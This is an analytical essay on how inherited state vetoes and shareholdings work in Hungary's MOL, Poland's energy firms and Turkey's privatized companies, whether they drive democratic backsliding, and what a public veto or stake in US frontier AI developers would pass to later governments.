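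Tisza also only narrowly passed the two-thirds threshold. Two thirds of the Hungarian parliament's 199 seats is 133, and Tisza's 71% is about 141. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would still have won a landslide by the standards of most democracies, but MCC would probably have collected its dividend and kept its shares. The electoral system contributed to the result because it gives the largest party a much bigger share of seats than of votes. Fidesz designed it that way when it expected to be the largest party.

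The lock was therefore well designed to survive an ordinary election defeat, but not one as severe as Fidesz suffered. It still delayed part of the recovery, since the Corvinus foundation can keep its MOL and Richter shares until 2027, though the government now has founder's rights over the foundation. The government also cannot recover what the foundations had already spent.

### A "25 percent owner" with 10% of the votes

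Magyar soon found out that the shares allowed him to do little. On 20 September 2026, MOL and Naftogaz, Ukraine's state energy company, signed a statement of intent about storing part of Ukraine's strategic fuel reserves in Hungary. The news first appeared in the Ukrainian press, and the next day an opposition politician asked Magyar in parliament why Hungarians had not heard it from their own government.

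Magyar replied that no Ukrainian oil store would be built in Hungary while Tisza governed. He said MOL had begun the talks under Orbán and continued them without the Tisza government's consent. He then read out a text message he had sent Hernádi the night before, which Haász (2026) quotes. In it, he called MOL's conduct completely unacceptable and told the company to treat the state from then on as "a 25 percent owner". Magyar added that they would see what the consequences were.

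MOL answered that it was at the very start of a process that could take years. Népszava's *Magyar Péter leszögezte, amíg Tisza-kormány van, nem épül ukrán kőolajtároló* (2026) reports that MOL saw no need yet to involve the government and would consult the authorities once the real work began. The company already stored reserves in Hungary for other EU and non-EU countries.

The best defence of MOL came from Somogyi (2026), whose *Ukrán üzemanyag-tároló* appeared in *Magyar Nemzet*, a daily that supports Fidesz. Somogyi argued that a shareholder is not a government, and that owning shares does not give the state an automatic veto over business talks. The state can attend meetings, vote and use any special rights it has. Somogyi asked which legal rule had obliged MOL to seek permission for a preliminary agreement, and wrote that Magyar had given no clear answer.

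She was right about the law. Magyar's figure of 25% is correct only if it includes the Corvinus foundation's shares, and the voting cap limits even that stake to 10% of the votes. The separate foundations may have had an advantage under the cap, which his government lost when it put their shares back under one owner. But it was odd for Fidesz's sympathisers to defend MOL's freedom to negotiate, since Fidesz's own parliamentary leader also said that a Ukrainian fuel depot would not serve Hungary's interests. The government can probably stop the project without any shares, because a fuel depot needs environmental and safety permits.

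Hernádi has run MOL for a quarter of a century. Szabó (2026) wrote in June, in *Hamarabb utolérheti a Tisztítótűz művelet a NER-t kiszolgáló Hernádi Zsoltot*, that Hernádi's involvement in the Orbán government's projects might now cost him the job, but noted that he had survived many changes of government. Haász's sources in business and energy policy considered him almost impossible to remove by votes alone, and most believed that Magyar would have to strike a deal with both Hernádi and the banker Sándor Csányi.

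The government may have other ways to press Hernádi. One businessman told Haász that Hernádi would not want to wake up one morning in the back of a black van in a Zagreb car park, apparently alluding to a Croatian bribery case against him. Hernádi denies wrongdoing. Nothing suggests that Magyar has used the threat of extradition to change the management of a listed company, but if a prime minister did so, it would be a worse abuse than anything he could do with 10% of the votes.

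A week after the speech, he had not followed it up. Some of Haász's sources thought that new criminal cases against Fidesz politicians had distracted him. Hernádi was still in his post in November, when he asked for EU money to help MOL give up Russian oil, according to Euronews' *Hungary's MOL seeks EU funding as CEO warns of costs* (2026). On 27 November, mfor.hu's *Algyőről jelentkezett be Hernádi Zsolt* (2026) described him reporting from Algyő, one of the company's oil and gas fields.

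The head of Hungary's state-owned Paks nuclear power plant had no such protection. On 17 November István Kapitány, the economy and energy minister, announced that Péter János Horváth's appointment there had ended with immediate effect (Somogyi 2026, *Kirúgta az atomerőmű vezérigazgatóját Kapitány*).

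## Veto shares that these governments inherited

When Péter Magyar's ministers took office on 12 May 2026, the Hungarian state owned a single share in MOL. The share let the state block a few decisions at shareholders' meetings but gave it no other say in appointments. The state held only that share until it recovered ordinary shares at the start of September. Of the cases in the three countries, this comes closest to a government inheriting only a veto from its opponents. Polish governments have also inherited vetoes from their rivals, but through laws that apply whether or not the state owns shares. The Turkish state holds special shares in several large companies, but the party that was in power when it sold those companies still governs.

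### Blocking and appointing

A government that appoints a company's managers influences every decision they make, including those that nobody foresaw when its right to appoint them was drafted. If a government has only a veto, it can block the decisions the veto covers once somebody proposes them, but it cannot order the company to hire a councillor, buy a newspaper or cut the price of petrol.

The Polish gas company PGNiG, which Orlen bought in 2022, had both kinds of right in its articles of association. PGNiG's *Special control rights* explains that the treasury could appoint and remove one supervisory board member as long as it held any shares. PGNiG also needed the treasury's written approval for gas import contracts and strategic investments. A minister could use the appointment right to give an ally a paid board seat and the approval right to block a bad gas deal.

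A dishonest government can still get favours out of a veto by charging for its consent. Suppose a decision is worth *V* to a company, a delay would cost it *D*, and a court would uphold the government's objection with probability *p*. If the company refuses to offer anything, it expects to lose

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*D*,

so it should be willing to give up favours worth nearly that much. A veto is therefore most open to abuse when it covers valuable decisions, when courts defer to the minister, and when even a failed objection causes a long delay.

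### MOL's "B" share

The "B" share dates from MOL's privatization in the 1990s, so Viktor Orbán's government had itself inherited it in 2010. The articles that MOL (2022) published require the holder's "yes" vote for some decisions of the shareholders' meeting:

| Proposal | Does it need the "B" share's consent? |
|---|---|
| Change the 10% voting cap, the three-quarters majority rules or the veto itself | Always |
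| Elect or dismiss directors, supervisory board members or auditors | Only if the board of directors does not support the proposal |
| Distribute profits | Only if the board does not support the proposal |
| Change the rules on share capital, the board's powers or how shareholders dismiss directors | Only if the board does not support the proposal |
| Transfer control of a Hungarian refinery | No |
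| Give up a blocking stake in the gas pipeline subsidiary | No |

Surprisingly, the state's special "B" share cannot stop either of the decisions in the last two rows, although these are the ones a government could most easily call strategic and the articles reserve both for the shareholders' meeting. The share mostly protects the sitting board. The state and the directors can together defeat other shareholders who oppose the board, but the share usually doesn't help the state block a proposal from the directors.

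MOL posted a newer version of its articles in May 2026, but nobody could have weakened the veto without the state's own vote.

The state still has this share. MOL's July statement of voting rights (MOL, 2026) confirms that the share carries the same eight votes that the state kept in 2021. Budapest Stock Exchange's *Company profile* lists 124,920,942 ordinary shares for the state, eight fewer than the number of votes MOL reported in September.

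Magyar's government therefore had a veto but no ordinary shares for almost four months. It is not known to have used the veto or threatened to, and it had little opportunity. The veto share matters only at a shareholders' meeting, and MOL had held its annual meeting on 10 April, before the change of government.

It would not have helped with what Magyar wanted either. His first dispute with MOL was over the dividend due to MCC, the college close to Fidesz. Shareholders had already approved that dividend, and a veto over profits applies only when the board opposes the payment. He later complained about MOL's talks with Ukraine's Naftogaz, but preliminary business talks do not go to a shareholders' meeting. To remove Zsolt Hernádi as a director, Magyar would need three quarters of the votes, which the "B" share does not supply. His government can at least give the special consent that such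 a dismissal also requires, so Fidesz cannot withhold it.

The veto even covers the 10% voting cap, which limits the government's own votes. Abolishing the cap requires both the government's consent and three quarters of the votes.

Magyar achieved more by other means. Budapest Business Journal's *Capped fuel prices to remain after new govt takes office* reports that he reached an agreement with Hernádi on fuel in April, when he held no office and controlled no shares. MOL also guaranteed uninterrupted supplies. Hernádi knew that Magyar would soon have a two-thirds majority in parliament, which would give him far more power over MOL than a veto over changes to its articles.

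Fidesz had not needed the "B" share much either. According to MOL's record of the April meeting (MOL 2026), holders of 54.59% of the voting shares attended and cast about 434 million votes in the first ballots. If the three foundations that had received MOL shares all attended and each voted up to the 10% cap, they supplied about 57% of those votes. In that case, trustees whom Orbán's government had chosen could have elected directors without any other shareholder's support.

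### Poland's power to object

Poland adopted its first general veto law in June 2005, under a government led by the Democratic Left Alliance. The law let the treasury veto certain management decisions and appoint observers in companies important to public order or security. The European Commission (2009) counted 13 such companies when it took Poland to the European Court of Justice over the law.

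Law and Justice inherited this veto within months, and Civic Platform inherited it in 2007. Neither party used it, as Donald Tusk's government acknowledged when it sent parliament a replacement bill, *Projekt ustawy o szczególnych uprawnieniach ministra właściwego do spraw Skarbu Państwa* (Prezes Rady Ministrów [Prime Minister], 2009). The government blamed the law's drafting, saying that companies could not tell which decisions they had to report, the law covered too many sectors, and the observers were expensive.

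A government that wants to replace a law has a reason to call it useless, but Tusk had no obvious reason to hide an objection by Law and Justice. So two rival parties held the same inherited veto over more than four years, and neither used it.

The replacement passed in March 2010. Sejm's *Ustawa o szczególnych uprawnieniach ministra właściwego do spraw Skarbu Państwa* (2010) limits the power to companies in electricity, oil and gas that own assets on the state's list of critical infrastructure. The state does not have to own any of the company. The treasury minister may object when managers dispose of a listed asset, such as a refinery, pipeline or port terminal. The minister may also object to resolutions that would:

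- dissolve the company, change its line of business or move its registered office abroad
- stop using a listed asset or change what it is for
- sell or lease the business or an organised part of it
- adopt a financial plan, an investment plan or a long-term strategy

In every case, the decision must be a real threat to the working, continuity or integrity of the infrastructure.

The procedure is quick. Managers have three days to report a decision to an employee who acts as the company's infrastructure representative. The representative then has four days to send the minister an opinion on whether to object. The minister can object within 14 days of receiving the opinion, and at most 30 days after the decision itself. The company can ask for reconsideration, which takes up to 14 days, and then go to an administrative court. If the company files each request the same day, the court should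 hear the case within about 72 days of the original decision.

Companies cannot carry out the decision in the meantime. Under Tusk's bill, the decision would have become void once the minister's objection was final. The law as passed voids the decision only if the court rejects the company's complaint or the company does not complain in time. A company can claim compensation for losses from a lawful objection, though the bill's explanation excludes lost profits.

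These limits would make it fairly hard for a minister to sell consent. The test of a real threat makes a court less likely to uphold a partisan objection, and the deadlines limit how long a company has to wait. The weak point is the last item on the list, financial and investment plans. Companies adopt these regularly, so a minister can regularly object, and a company that has to wait two months for its investment plan may prefer to settle.

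In November 2015, Law and Justice inherited the treasury minister's right to object. It closed the treasury ministry in early 2017, which BiznesAlert's *A New Approach to Companies with State Treasury Shareholding* describes as a signal that privatization was over, but the right to object remained. In December 2023 the right returned to Tusk, whose earlier government had introduced the law. No minister from either side is known to have used it.

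The merger of Orlen and Lotos was the most obvious occasion to use the veto. To complete the merger, the companies sold Saudi Aramco 30% of the Gdańsk refinery, and the 2010 law covers refineries. The law is meant to protect fuel supplies, and it lets the minister who exercises the state's shareholder rights object. In this case that was the state assets minister, who supported the merger and asked the cabinet to approve it, so he was unlikely to use the veto.

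An objection might have failed in court, since even the industry minister in Tusk's later government thought the sales had not harmed fuel security. But somebody independent of the deal should have assessed that risk beforehand. NIK, the state audit office, did so only afterwards and had no power to stop the sales.

### A list of protected companies

Poland also has a veto over who may buy certain companies, and this one has a clearer record of use. Parliament passed the law behind it in July 2015, in Civic Platform's last months in office. The law lets the government list companies by regulation and block anyone from buying a large stake in them.

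Law and Justice soon saw that the list could give it a veto over who bought a company. The French power company EDF was considering leaving Poland, and Industrial Info's *Poland to block sale of key energy assets* quotes the energy minister, Krzysztof Tchórzewski, as saying that by listing EDF "we are gaining the right to veto a potential buyer". The list also included the heat and power plants of Finland's Fortum and companies the state already controlled, such as KGHM and Tauron.

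In 2017 PGE, a state-controlled power company whose managers the government could choose, bought EDF's main Polish power and heating business. The minister's remark had made it clear to every foreign bidder that the government might refuse its purchase, which is likely to reduce what such bidders offer. If so, the veto helped PGE buy a competitor by making the other buyers less attractive, even though Law and Justice could not have ordered EDF to sell to PGE. PGE might have won anyway, and a government can have good reasons to care who owns the country's power stations.

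Tusk's current government then used the same law to list the broadcasters TVN and Polsat before the 2025 presidential election. Tusk's party, Civic Platform, had created the veto, and Law and Justice had applied it to power stations. Neither party repealed it while in power. The government can extend the veto to more companies by regulation, without a new vote in parliament.

### Turkey's special shares

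The Turkish state kept one privileged share in each of several companies when it sold most or all of its ordinary shares. The treasury holds the one in Türk Telekom, which lets it block a transfer of control. The state's privatization agency holds those in Turkish Airlines, the refiner Tüpraş and the steelmaker Erdemir. At Tüpraş and Erdemir, the state can stop the company from closing its main plants or substantially cutting their capacity.

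These shares also come with a seat on the board, so they give the government more than a veto. One director cannot run a company, but can see its plans and tell the government about them.

The AKP was already in power when the state gave up its majorities in these four companies between 2004 and 2006, so nobody can say what a rival party would do with the special shares. At Türk Telekom and Turkish Airlines, the Turkey Wealth Fund's ordinary shares now give the government much more influence than the special shares do. Tüpraş and Erdemir are better tests of the special shares, because private industry controls Tüpraş and the armed forces' pension fund controls Erdemir.

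Tüpraş belongs to the Koç group, which angered the government in 2013 when one of its hotels sheltered protesters from Istanbul's Gezi Park. Weeks later, tax inspectors searched Tüpraş's offices. The government denied that the search was a reprisal. If it did want to punish Koç, the special share would not have helped, because it gave the state a right to keep refineries open, which Koç wanted to do anyway.

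### Why there is so little recorded use

One explanation is that vetoes are of little use for party purposes. Almost everything that Law and Justice did with Orlen required managers to act. They bought newspapers, placed advertisements and, if prosecutors are right, sold petrol at a loss before an election. A veto over refineries and pipelines could not have made them do any of this.

The other explanation is that these governments had a better way to control companies than the veto. The Polish minister who could object to Orlen's decisions could also have the treasury vote to replace its supervisory board. A government had no reason to fight a company in court when the company's managers already owed it their jobs. The rarity of objections in such companies is therefore weak evidence of what a party would do if it had only a veto.

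Two cases help distinguish between the explanations, because the government did not control the company's management in either. Magyar's government did not use its veto at MOL, while Law and Justice immediately threatened to use its veto over EDF's buyers. The difference seems to be in what the vetoes covered. The "B" share mostly protects MOL's board from other shareholders, which was no use to Magyar. The Polish list covered the ownership of power stations, which Law and Justice cared strongly about. The minister's warning could also affect bidders without a court first finding a threat to infrastructure.

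Both explanations are therefore partly right, but neither means that an inherited veto is safe. A party will not use a veto if it covers nothing the party wants or if the party already chooses the managers. A government that cannot choose the managers has good reason to use a veto over a decision that matters to it.

Official records also miss some uses of these powers. MOL publishes its shareholders' resolutions with vote counts, so a refusal of consent at a meeting would probably become known. Poland's 2010 law is much less transparent. The infrastructure representative may attend and speak at the relevant management board meetings, and reports to the minister under the rules on classified information. A representative who knows that the minister would object can warn the managers before they vote. If they then drop the plan, the minister never has to issue an objection, and outsiders can't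 tell whether the law stopped a dangerous plan or the minister protected a political ally.

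## Whether state shareholdings cause democratic backsliding

The AKP in 2002, Fidesz in 2010 and Law and Justice in 2015 all won power while their rivals controlled the state's shares. So the shares did not keep the rivals in office, and they cannot explain how the three parties got into government. They might still explain why the parties stayed in power so long and did so much damage.

The argument that state shareholdings cause backsliding has three premises:

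1. Shares in large companies give the ruling party money, jobs and media.
2. The party uses these to win votes it would not otherwise have won.
3. Its victories give it time to weaken the courts, the media and the election rules, after which it can take even more from the companies.

The argument also assumes that the party could not have got the same advantages some other way.

### From company money to votes

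The first premise is well supported. Polish governments replaced large numbers of company board members, Orlen bought newspapers, and Turkish state banks lent selectively before local elections. Kozarzewski adds that Polish politicians kept loss-making mines open to please voters and had state companies sponsor sports and cultural events. During the pandemic in 2020, when President Duda was running for re-election, KGHM bought medical equipment, including face masks that did not meet European standards. Piątek notes that Duda and the prime minister turned the purchase into a publicity campaign.

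The second premise is plausible, but there is no good estimate of how many votes state companies won for any of the three parties. Verfassungsblog's *Market Power, Democracy and (Un)Fair Elections* (2023), published the day after Law and Justice lost its majority, argues that support from state-controlled firms had undermined a level playing field, which could mean that it shifted the vote by half a percentage point or by five points.

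Better measurements exist for related tools. Piątek cites a study which found that Rodzina 500+, a new child benefit funded from the state budget, significantly raised Law and Justice's vote share in 2019. *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?* (Sinanoglu, Way and Levitsky, 2025) cites a study of Russia's 1999 election which found that exposure to independent television raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 percentage points. A national television channel reaches many more people than Polska Press's regional dailies, so Orlen's purchase of those papers probably had a much smaller effect.

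A small effect could still have mattered. Law and Justice won 235 seats in 2019, the same number as in 2015 and only four more than it needed for a majority.

### Courts first, companies later

The timing of events in Poland counts against the third premise. Law and Justice moved against the Constitutional Tribunal within weeks of taking office in November 2015, when it had only begun to replace company boards. Orlen agreed to buy Polska Press five years later. The party already had the parliamentary majority and friendly president it needed for its first attack on the courts. Fidesz needed company money even less, because its two-thirds majority in 2010 let it write a new constitution.

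*What makes authoritarian capitalism Authoritarian?* (Sallai and Schnyder, 2019) describes the same order of events in Hungary. Based on interviews with business leaders, it concludes that Orbán's government moved from "democratic backsliding" into "economic backsliding".

*Why did Turkish democracy collapse?* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2020) dates the steady decline to 2011 and the final breakdown to the two years after the June 2015 parliamentary election. The Turkey Wealth Fund came too late to have caused much of this. Timing does not rule out the state banks, which the AKP had controlled from the start.

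The decline does not match changes in the amount of state ownership either. Kozarzewski estimates that the state's share of Poland's non-financial companies has stayed roughly the same for almost a decade. In that time, Poland's democracy score fell steeply and then recovered much of the loss. In banking, however, state-controlled banks' share of assets rose from 22.9% in 2001 to 39.3% in 2023. The custom of giving board seats to the election winner is also 20 years older than the backsliding. If the shares by themselves harmed democracy, Polish democracy should have declined much earlier.

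This evidence rules out shareholdings as the trigger for backsliding, but company money may still have helped a party that had already attacked the courts win a second term.

### What drives the ruling party

Most scholars of these countries treat state companies as something a party uses, and disagree about why it uses them.

Kozarzewski comes closest to blaming the companies for backsliding, because of the rents that politicians draw from them. People who receive posts and favours repay the politicians with political support, and weak public oversight lets this continue. Dimitrova similarly attributes backsliding across Central and Eastern Europe to rent-seeking elites capturing the state. This theory explains why every Polish party wanted to keep the companies, but not why only one party attacked the courts. Kozarzewski partly fills this gap by citing Sękowski, who notes that after 2015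 politicians also began to treat the companies as a tool for consolidating power.

Piątek instead starts from the desire for power. He applies the economist Judit Ricz's model of "illiberal state capitalism", in which the ruling party's ultimate aim is to monopolise political power and hold it for as long as possible. The party intervenes in the economy to that end, and its intervention and its political power strengthen each other. Piątek finds almost all of Ricz's 11 features in Poland, from patronage to attacks on the press, but a checklist can only show that the features occur together, not which of them produced the others.

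Esen and Gumuscu emphasise the fear of losing power. They use the political scientist Robert Dahl's framework, in which a government tolerates its opponents as long as losing power would harm it less than repressing them. The AKP gave contracts to friendly businesses and welfare to poor urban voters, often taking the resources from earlier beneficiaries. Both groups then feared that a new government would take these resources from them, and party leaders feared prosecution. Losing power would therefore have harmed the party more, while repression harmed it less because its supporters accepted it.

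This is the most precise mechanism any of these scholars offers, but the evidence for it is indirect. Esen and Gumuscu cite a 2017 survey in which 89% of AKP voters supported the confiscation of certain firms after the coup attempt. The survey does not show that people who had received more from the party were more willing to accept repression. Party loyalty or religion might explain the answers just as well.

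In *The return of the visible hand* (2020), Schnyder and Sallai urge scholars to study struggles over who controls the state rather than focus on tools such as state ownership. They do include ownership in their account of Hungary, alongside regulation, corruption and public procurement. There, "authoritarian shareholding" means predatory nationalisations and forced buyouts of independent firms.

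Bálint Magyar, a sociologist and former education minister who shares a surname with the current prime minister, goes further. In *Post-Communist Mafia State* (2016) he describes Fidesz's Hungary as the property of an "adopted political family", whose head used state power to take wealth and distribute it among loyal members. On this view it hardly matters whether the state, an oligarch or a front man formally owns a company. The description fits MBH Bank well but Poland badly, since Kozarzewski finds no oligarchs there powerful enough to take over economic policy. The description also makes Hungary's peaceful handover of power in May 2026 surprising.

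In *The Political Economy of State Capture in Central Europe*, Innes looks at the opposition as well as the ruling party. After the social democratic left collapsed in Hungary and Poland, parties there tried to re-establish a political monopoly. This helps explain the timing of the backsliding, because party competition changed shortly before it, while state ownership long predated it.

### Norway has the shares without the backsliding

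V-Dem's experts judge that Norway's state owns slightly more of the economy than Poland's does. Kozarzewski's figures also include a World Bank score for government effectiveness, which covers the competence and independence of the civil service and the quality of policy.

| Country | Sectors with state control (OECD, 0–6, higher means more) | State ownership (V-Dem, 0–4, lower means more) | Government effectiveness (−2.5 to 2.5) |
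|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3.00 | 2.75 | 1.80 |
| Sweden | 2.40 | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| France | 4.22 | 3.20 | 1.14 |
| Poland | 4.75 | 2.83 | 0.42 |
| Hungary | 2.78 | 2.14 | 0.37 |
| Slovakia | 1.04 | 3.13 | 0.23 |

Kozarzewski argues that state ownership can work in Norway and France because their governance is mature and transparent, and that the same arrangements may fail in Poland. Polish ministries often regulate the companies they control. Governments there also fill board seats on political grounds, although OECD guidelines call for open appointments on merit.

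Norway's appointment procedure is more elaborate. At Equinor, an oil company in which the state owns 67%, a nomination committee proposes candidates and a corporate assembly elects the board. Employees choose a third of the assembly and shareholders choose the rest. But the state has enough votes to decide all the shareholders' seats, so a determined government could probably put its supporters in charge of Equinor, much as a Polish government can at Orlen. The procedure would make this slower and more visible, but most of the protection must come from ministers' restraint and from officials, journalists and voters who would object to such a takeover.

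The effectiveness scores seem to support the view that weak institutions come first. But they are from 2023, after Fidesz had governed Hungary for 13 years and Law and Justice had governed Poland for eight, so backsliding may have partly caused the low scores. China scores 0.68, higher than Poland, so an effective government does not guarantee democracy.

Slovakia, by contrast, has the lowest OECD score for state control of companies of any post-communist EU member. Yet *Democratic Erosion in Central Europe* (Krim, 2026) includes it in a study of backsliding between 2023 and 2026. Extensive state control of companies therefore appears to be neither necessary for backsliding nor enough to cause it.

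### Other ways to get the same advantages

Governments in Hungary and Turkey also relied on tools that did not require owning shares. Sinanoglu and colleagues describe how Orbán used special taxes to push out foreign supermarkets and gave a business ally a monopoly in the tobacco industry. When the media owner Lajos Simicska turned against Orbán, his construction company lost its public contracts, and he soon lost his media empire.

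In Turkey, the tax office fined Aydın Doğan's group 3.8 billion lira after its outlets covered a charity scandal involving the AKP. The pressure on Doğan to sell the outlets started with that fine, although the later sale needed a loan from a state bank. The government's audit of Koç lasted 18 months and ended in a settlement.

Procurement was larger still. Esen and Gumuscu cite a study of 50,000 high-value public contracts from 2004 to 2011, in which politically connected firms won 40%. In Review of Democracy's *Informal Power in Hungary and Poland* (2023), the political scientist Edit Zgut-Przybylska says that corruption that rewards political clients, media capture and pressure on voters reinforce one another. A ruling party can do all three without state shareholdings.

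Selling the companies may not help either. The AKP sold public assets worth $62 billion between 2002 and 2017, compared with $8 billion over the previous two decades. Esen and Gumuscu say that most of the sales favoured its supporters. *Opportunistic privatization* (2023), a study of Serbia from 2001 to 2019, finds that sales rose significantly before elections and that firms sold in those periods fetched lower prices. It argues that politicians can use subsidies to get new private managers to serve the politicians' interests, and may even prefer this to keeping the firm in state ownership.

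The assumption that a party could not get these advantages elsewhere is therefore false for Hungary and doubtful for Turkey. It is more plausible for Poland, where earlier privatizations were fairly transparent and many buyers were foreign investors with no ties to local politicians. Law and Justice had fewer billionaire allies, which made Orlen more valuable to it.

### What an election defeat proves

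Recent election results suggest that state companies and loyal media cannot decide elections. Law and Justice lost its majority in 2023, and Fidesz lost in 2026. In Turkey's local elections of March 2024, the main opposition party won the most votes nationwide and kept Istanbul and Ankara.

These defeats show only that the advantage had a limit. Suppose company money and friendly newspapers move 3% of voters from the opposition to the government, which cuts the opposition's lead by 6 points. An opposition that would have won a fair election by 4 points loses by 2, while one that would have won by 10 still wins by 4. A government's defeat therefore shows that its advantage was smaller than the lead the opposition would have had in a fair election. In a landslide like Tisza's, that lead would have been large, so the advantage could still have been large too.

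Counting only the last election is also misleading. Since 2010, Fidesz and Law and Justice have between them won four of the six parliamentary elections they faced as the governing party. Szwed (2025) sees good reasons to question whether elections under the two parties were fully free. But popular governments also win re-election, and Fidesz had advantages unrelated to state shareholdings. Transnational Institute's *Authoritarian capitalism in Hungary* lists heavily gerrymandered districts, biased media and a divided opposition among the direct political reasons for the party's dominance.

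In 2019 the AKP refused to accept its defeat in Istanbul and obtained a rerun, which it lost by about 10 points. Esen and Gumuscu attribute the refusal to the income the city generated through building permits, land and municipal companies. This is some of the best evidence that publicly owned companies can give a party a reason to resist giving up power.

But Law and Justice and Fidesz both gave up power, even though they had more to lose than control of a city hall. Esen and Gumuscu had suggested that their model might also apply to Poland and Hungary, and the two handovers are evidence against that. In Poland, parties customarily take turns controlling the state companies, which may have made defeat less frightening, though the prosecutions since 2023 could change that.

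### Comparisons across many countries

No cross-country study settles whether state shareholdings make a democracy decline.

Sinanoglu and colleagues make the broadest case that state shareholdings cause democratic backsliding. They compare V-Dem's measure of state ownership and the Heritage Foundation's Index of Economic Freedom with countries' political regimes. They report a "very strong correlation", with almost all heavily state-controlled economies under authoritarian rule, but give no effect size. They also compare how democratic countries are, not whether they are becoming less democratic. The Heritage index partly measures the rule of law, so some of the correlation is automatic. The comparison is also mostly about extremes such as Russia, so it is weak evidence about a country where the state owns a third of the biggest bank.

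The causation may also run the other way, with an existing regime acquiring shares to protect itself. Carney, who examined 607 listed firms for 1996 and 856 for 2008 across seven East Asian economies, argues that one-party regimes hold more state-owned listed companies because these companies help the regimes survive financial crises and deny money to the opposition.

Greene's *The Political Economy of Authoritarian Single-Party Dominance* (2010) has the most relevant design because it follows countries over time. Greene finds that dominant parties keep winning while they can use public resources for politics, and fail once privatization takes those resources away. This supports the second premise. But his cases are authoritarian regimes, so they are better evidence of how a dominant party lasts than of how a democracy declines. Turkey also fits his theory poorly, since the AKP became more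 dominant during the largest privatization programme in the country's history. Esen and Gumuscu explain this by arguing that privatization weakens a ruling party only if the buyers are independent of it.

Other large studies point to different causes. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, find that economic inequality is one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion, though Poland and Hungary are not very unequal by world standards. Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023) compared 97 democracies and found that international economic and political integration made backsliding more likely, because it gave aspiring autocrats resources and support. A convincing study of shareholdings would have to account for both inequality and integration, and measure state control, including control through minority stakes, before the decline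 began.

### Amplifier, cause or symptom

In Poland, state shareholdings worsened democratic backsliding that had other causes. Law and Justice had its own reasons for attacking the courts, and it had enough votes in parliament to do so. It then used the companies to reward supporters and buy newspapers without asking parliament for money. The size of the effect is unknown, though the party had four more seats than it needed for a majority and may not have needed much help.

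State shareholdings in Hungary were mostly a symptom of democratic backsliding, because Orbán's government already dominated parliament when it moved public wealth into MBH and the foundations. The Turkey Wealth Fund is also a symptom, since Erdoğan became its chairman after voters had approved his executive presidency. Turkey's state banks amplified backsliding, because the AKP could use their lending in contested provinces and in media sales.

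None of the three countries provides evidence that state shareholdings started democratic backsliding. If Poland had sold its shares in Orlen to independent investors in 2014, Law and Justice would still have attacked the Constitutional Tribunal in 2015, but it would have needed another buyer for the 20 regional dailies that Orlen bought.

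## What a change of party does to a state veto over an AI developer

In the summer of 2026, President Donald Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each argued for a different kind of public stake in the companies that build the most capable AI models. The winner of the next election would inherit a source of income under Altman's plan, but half the votes in every large AI company under Sanders's.

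### The American proposals of 2026

| Kind of stake | American example | What the next government would inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | OpenAI's reported offer of 5% | Dividends, if the company pays any |
| Voting stake | Sanders's bill for 50% of each large AI company | Half the votes, and seats on the boards |
| Veto share | The government's special share in U.S. Steel | A right to block certain decisions |

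The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's funding round in March. According to a Reuters story on CTV News, Altman wants other American developers to contribute the same percentage to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. None of these reports mentions voting rights or a veto.

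Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July.

Trump had raised the idea in public a month earlier. On 5 June he told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). He gave no terms, and none were public as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). No agreement is known to have followed.

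Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make every company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of each class of shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more. Founders who hold shares with extra votes could not use them to keep control, because the fund would get as many of those shares as they have.

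A 50% stake gives the fund much more than a veto. If every shareholder voted, the fund could block anything by forcing a tie, and if any other shareholder didn't vote, it would have a majority. The bill also requires the fund to appoint as many representatives to each board as its shares allow. These directors could pursue worker welfare or public safety at the company's expense, and nobody could sue them for it.

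A commission of seven would cast the fund's votes. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, Trump would choose the first commissioners.

That is unlikely to happen soon. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) records no action on the bill since 18 June, when Sanders introduced it and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican Congress. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

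No American frontier AI developer is known to have given the government a veto share. The closest example is U.S. Steel, in which the Trump administration demanded a special share before it would let Japan's Nippon Steel take over the company. The Congressional Research Service notes that government investments in AI firms in China often come with some rights over the firms' decisions.

### Four claims about an inherited veto

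The argument against creating a veto share in an AI developer depends on four claims:

1. The veto passes to whoever wins office.
2. Governments have used their rights over companies for party ends.
3. A veto is enough for such use, even without board seats or ordinary shares.
4. Control over a frontier AI developer is worth the effort to a governing party.

If all four are true, a government that creates a veto to protect the public also gives later governments a way to abuse it.

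**The party that wins an election takes over the state's veto.** In Hungary, Péter Magyar's government inherited the veto share in MOL from Viktor Orbán's. In Poland, the minister's right to object to decisions about refineries and pipelines has changed hands twice since 2010.

Congress could try to prevent this by giving the veto to people who do not leave when the president does. Under Sanders's bill, commissioners serve for five years, and the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If the first seven took office in 2027, a president elected in 2028 would normally have to wait until 2032 to replace them.

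This would delay the inheritance but not prevent it. The bill does not stagger the seven commissioners' terms, so they would all end at about the same time, and a single president could then fill every seat. Up to four of the seven commissioners may belong to one party, which is enough for a majority.

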